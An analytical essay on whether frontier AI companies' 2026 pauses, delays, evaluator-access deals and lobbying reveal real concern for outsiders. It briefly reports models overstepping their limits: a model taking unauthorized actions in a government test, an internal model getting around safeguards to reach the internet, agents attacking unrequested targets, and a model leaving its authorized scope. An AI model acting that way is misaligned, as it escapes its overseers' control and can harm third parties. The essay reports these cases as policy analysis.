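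At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise had no exception for competition. The three companies can still claim to be keeping it, because each company sets its own thresholds.

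Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of what each framework lacked was already in a competitor's. Few frameworks specified when the company would stop development. The scores measure the quality of the written plans and don't show whether companies follow them.

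In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full account of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The delay is consistent with competition hurrying releases, but neither study can establish that competition caused the low scores. OpenAI faced as much competition as anyone and still came first on the White House list. Most of what that list rewards takes fairly little effort, and a company in a close race can publish a report on its model without falling behind.

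### What a conditional promise needs

A company's promise to slow down if others do can be sensible, though it may also be just an excuse. Slowing down together avoids both the higher cost of being cautious alone and the loss of business to careless rivals. Suppose two developers have agreed to go slowly, and one that secretly speeds up gains $500 million a month until the other notices. The other then speeds up too, and the renewed race leaves each $3 billion worse off than if both had kept the agreement, so cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than six months.

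The developers therefore need to observe more than one another's product releases, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of this delay, pacing lasts in the middle range of risk only if each company learns quickly enough what the other has built. They suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay. Information about a rival can thus help companies cooperate when they are able to respond to it, although it can make a race more dangerous when they move only once.

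A company's promise to slow down if its competitors do needs a trigger, a definite event that brings the promise into force. If each of three companies waits for the other two to begin, none will slow down, even if all three are sincere. They could avoid this by making promises that take effect together. American states in the National Popular Vote compact, for example, have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. Developers could agree on a list of companies that must sign, a limit on computing for new training runs and a start date. They would also need a clear rule for when a breach releases the others, or a company that wanted to race could claim that another had broken the agreement first.

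Finally, developers need legal permission to coordinate, since an agreement to delay better products may violate antitrust law. A company can announce its own conditions without an agreement, but publicly inviting rivals to do the same also carries some legal risk. Gan notes that American courts weigh the benefits of certain research ventures and standard-setting activities against their harms, and argues that standards on safety and the pace of research should be treated differently from deals on prices or output. Developers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although a statute would protect them more firmly.

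Even with all three, a conditional promise can fail if the companies think the danger is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is below the lower threshold, no inspection is fast enough to sustain pacing, because each company would rather race even if its rival responded at once. If the leaders underestimate the hazard, they will race for the same reason, however well they can monitor each other.

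## What companies gave up in 2026, and what they lobbied for

A company that promises to slow down if others do gives up nothing until the others slow down. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also stopped work or held models back without waiting for an agreement. They lost time and money by doing so, which makes these decisions better evidence of how much the companies care about harm to others than a charter or an essay. During the same months, the companies lobbied over rules that would bind all of them.

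### What each motive predicts

When a company gives something up, that shows concern beyond profit only if other motives don't explain the decision equally well. The main alternatives are profit, legal risk, fear of regulation and publicity.

| Motive | When the company would act | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for outsiders | Before anything goes wrong, even if nobody would find out | Stop whatever is most dangerous, including work inside the company |
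| Profit | When a fault threatens to cost more than the delay | Fix the fault and resume quickly |
| Legal exposure | After an incident, when carrying on would look reckless in court | Stop the activity that failed and document the repair |
| Fear of regulation | When lawmakers are considering rules | Adopt a mild version of the rule first |
| Publicity | When many people are watching | Announce something visible and fairly cheap |

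A pause is weak evidence of a company's motives if almost any company would pause in the same situation, so its timing matters a lot. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to care about outsiders or not. If 95% of companies that care and 85% of those that don't would pause after a public break-in, a pause raises the outsider's estimate that the company cares from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of companies that care and 30% of those that don't would delay a model before anything had gone wrong, a delay raises the estimate from 50% to 67%.

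Publicity is hard to separate from concern, because a company that wants its rivals to copy its restraint has to publicize it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that some recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei is the only source for this account. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

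### Eight pauses and delays

| Act | How long | What prompted it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its model Mythos | February to June | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses some training and delays its largest planned run | Two weeks for the pause, until 28 August for the run | The break-in at Hugging Face | A few weeks of progress |
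| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Its own models' unauthorized actions | A few weeks of progress on unreleased models |
| OpenAI stops training and tests in which its most capable models use tools | From September | A model that got onto the internet without permission | Lost ground to rivals, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely, when reported in September | Poor results in internal tests | Sales of a new flagship model |
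| Meta delays a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | Unclear |
| Anthropic holds back general release of newer frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | No known incident | Some sales |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Perhaps $1.5 billion in sales |

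The August pauses followed incidents that the whole industry was discussing. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock-market listings at the time. A company that cared only about its owners would probably have paused too, if only because a second break-in during the preparations could have been ruinous.

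OpenAI used the time to introduce monitors that alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert by then. Anthropic used it to build a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and to cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. In April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work. That transfer is slightly better evidence of concern than the summer pause, although good security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

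Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. It also followed an incident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The first pause had ended only weeks earlier, so the repairs made in August were evidently not enough.

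OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because profit, legal exposure and concern about harm were all reasons to make it. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The public had not seen those tests, and OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product. But if OpenAI had released the model and it had damaged customers' systems, anyone suing the company could have used the test results as strong evidence.

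Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay in September while implying that the industry did not need a joint slowdown. The delay suits his argument that each company already has enough reason to be careful. Without a date or a description of the fault, it is impossible to tell whether the delay was an expensive sacrifice or an ordinary delay to an unfinished product.

### Delays that followed no known incident

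*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, the first and longest of the delays. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic didn't wait for a customer's system to fail before holding the model back, and four months is a long time in a market where the best model changes so often. The delay is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will accept a loss to protect outsiders.

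It isn't conclusive, though. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone could expect lawsuits and a hostile government, and the decision also drew attention to how capable Mythos was. The size of the sacrifice is Amodei's own estimate. Anthropic's weeks-long suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026) doesn't belong in the table because the government forced it.

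In November, Anthropic announced two more delays. It would not make new frontier models generally available until it was better at flagging misuse. It had also put off pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, for its next model. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and that he would extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied.

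If the next model raised Anthropic's sales of about $67 billion a year by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in sales and less in profit. A purely selfish company worth $1.5 trillion would accept that delay if it lowered the chance of ruin by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster were Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, a company that counted all the harm would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.03 points. The delay is evidence of Anthropic's motives only if Anthropic expected a reduction between those two figures.

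Part of the work would also pay for itself. A thief who copied the weights could run Anthropic's best model without paying to train it, so investors should also want the weights to be well protected. Alignment work benefits customers too, but much of the benefit of preventing a model from attacking third parties goes to those third parties.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when pretraining begins. But it accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus could bring a lawsuit. The disclosure is also weak evidence against the publicity motive, because Anthropic had made the decision at least a month before Amodei's essay and first described it as a risk. Anthropic kept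 releasing commercial products, however. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise isn't clear evidence that investors rewarded caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as the index provider MSCI added it, and the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay. The price therefore doesn't show whether investors thought the delay would cost anything.

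### Two essays, a memo and an accord

Amodei had dismissed earlier calls for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers would not have known what to do with extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying their alignment then would have been, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought models had become informative enough to study, and he wanted an extra year or two before they reached critical levels of capability.

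He had been persuaded because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then trying to include authoritarian governments. The last two steps depended on other people. Companies would need permission under antitrust law to agree on limits, and President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

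Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, which was to let others check its work. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but noted that it is not the same as slowing the work down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

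The second essay, on 30 November, was more specific and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to stop models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, so that people could study the new model first. Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

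Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. If the company trained four models a year that advanced the frontier, its rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for a total of eight weeks, compared with eight to twelve months under the proposed law. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which projects qualify. The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly what one would expect from a company that thinks a long wait is right but doesn't want to fall behind competitors by waiting alone, though a company that merely wanted to look careful might also choose 14 days.

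The six-week delay also came while Anthropic was speeding up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year at that pace as in a year at the old one. It would actually make more, because other research continues while pretraining is paused.

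A few hours after the second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a memo proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposal would need an agreed measure of how far a system exceeds human ability, which is harder to define than a number of days. OpenAI also wanted common standards, so that a company that tests for longer doesn't lose out to a faster one.

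Hassabis has also supported pacing. He proposed an industry-wide standards body in July, and *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September he said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path. Google then released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. A company can endorse coordination and keep releasing models until coordination begins, but its endorsement is then no evidence that it is willing to give anything up.

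The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September was the only document that all these companies signed. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman, Amodei and Musk. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to hear from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

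Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts it with a June order under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine frontier models before release. The White House had since moved towards what Trump called "self-policing". Fear of regulation explains the companies' signatures very well, because the accord let them adopt a mild rule while Congress was considering stricter ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had to do almost nothing new, since both had promised more 17 days earlier. A company such as xAI would have to do much more if it complied.

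### Whether the evaluators got their desks

Admitting an inspector can be better evidence of a company's good intentions than a delay. A six-week delay sets back careful and careless companies about equally, but a company that breaks its own safety rules has more to fear from someone who can read its records. Inspection provides this evidence only if the inspector has broad access and is free to publish.

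In his September essay, Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman made the same promise that day. But both companies then sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and in mid-October it announced an agreement with METR. OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

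| What the pledge implied | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| See what employees see | Roughly what its risk-assessment teams see, except model architecture, customer data and legally privileged papers | Selected models, records and researchers, but not the company's internal chat |
| Check whether the company follows its own safety practices | Included | Not covered by any of the four assessments |
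| Publish without the company's approval | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | It varies, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers and office space. By November, shortly before Anthropic asked Congress for a limit on the speed of AI development, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's own development had roughly doubled in speed. A company that wanted the limit might have welcomed that estimate, but a company that wanted only praise from its evaluators would not have.

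The agreement puts architecture off limits, so METR may not be able to tell whether Anthropic is adopting a recurrent design like Astra's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic cites large banks as its model, but they have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of one of the company's risk reports, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

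OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi thinks resembles contract work.

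These projects are useful, and no law forced OpenAI to start them. But Altman had promised continuing access like an employee's, and short studies with an agreed scope do not provide that. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

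On this evidence, Anthropic has kept most of its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has started with something weaker. thezvi thinks Anthropic falls short too, and he blames the burden of protecting intellectual property, which affects even companies with no other reason for secrecy.

### State laws and campaign money

A company can be careful with its own models and still oppose industry-wide rules, or the other way round. Its lobbying shows which rules it would accept if they also applied to its rivals.

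Anthropic has supported more of the state safety laws than its rivals have, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. He proposed mandatory tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

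OpenAI's position has been less consistent. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. When California considered SB 53 the next year, OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable European or federal rules. In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would shield a developer from liability for a catastrophe if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill. Such a shield would remove even the limited deterrent that liability provides against carelessness, so OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with its calls for caution.

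A company that supports a law may still not take it seriously. thezvi writes that Anthropic prepared one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy separately. He fears that companies will give regulators one document and follow another. A company has an innocent reason to keep two documents. It can be penalized for breaking promises in the legal one, so it can be more ambitious in the other. But then only the less ambitious promises are legally enforceable.

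Political spending is easier to measure. The super PAC Leading the Future had $75 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, and Meta set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and in June it promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposals. Twenty million dollars is a large sum in politics, but it is only about 0.03% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's later rate, so it is weak evidence of how much profit the company would sacrifice.

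It is uncertain whether this money buys results. The usual precedent is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that there was only weak evidence it had swung elections. The AI industry and Senator Ted Cruz wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but could not find even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium on those laws. By late 2026, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made a federal safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

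One could therefore read the November proposals as an attempt to shape a law that was coming anyway. That may explain some of OpenAI's timing, but it explains less of Anthropic's, because Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June and had supported state laws in 2025, when the White House was hostile and federal rules looked unlikely.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by making entry expensive for newcomers. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei's worries were sincere. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge after the November essay. He mainly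 argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't, according to an Axios report that the news site Ya Libnan reposted.

The economics behind Sacks's objection is sound. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they take 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. However, Anthropic's June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, and most small custom models would fall well below it. Small models that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous, so the threshold could leave some of the danger unregulated, but extending the rules to those models would strengthen Sacks's objection.

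In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei rejects two other things that a company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to request from Congress. He opposes having federal safety law override stricter state laws, saying it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. He would keep the existing negligence rules, which are less demanding than strict liability, but his position would still be strange for a company that mainly wanted protection.

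The speed limit also fits the charge poorly, because a wait before using the newest model in research most disadvantages the developer whose models are best at research and gives others time to catch up. Other parts of the programme suit Anthropic better. Amodei supports three bills that would slow Chinese competitors by tightening controls on advanced chips. A general limit on pace could also keep the leading companies in front, and Alberto notes that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier when Amodei proposed it.

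When people ask why companies don't simply behave well, Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This is a good argument for using law to deal with careless rivals, but it does not show that any particular rule is well designed. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the first for moral reasons and the second for profit. Anthropic could have both motives, and the rule might still be a good one. The need for a law also does not excuse a company from acting before one passes. Amodei agrees, and wrote in September that because legislation takes time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

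Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, because a court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it earlier the same year. In June, Amodei had proposed limiting the power to block a model to four named risks, with protections against political favouritism. An official who wanted to punish a company could still describe its model as a cyber risk, so the protection would depend on independent testers and on courts that can act within weeks.
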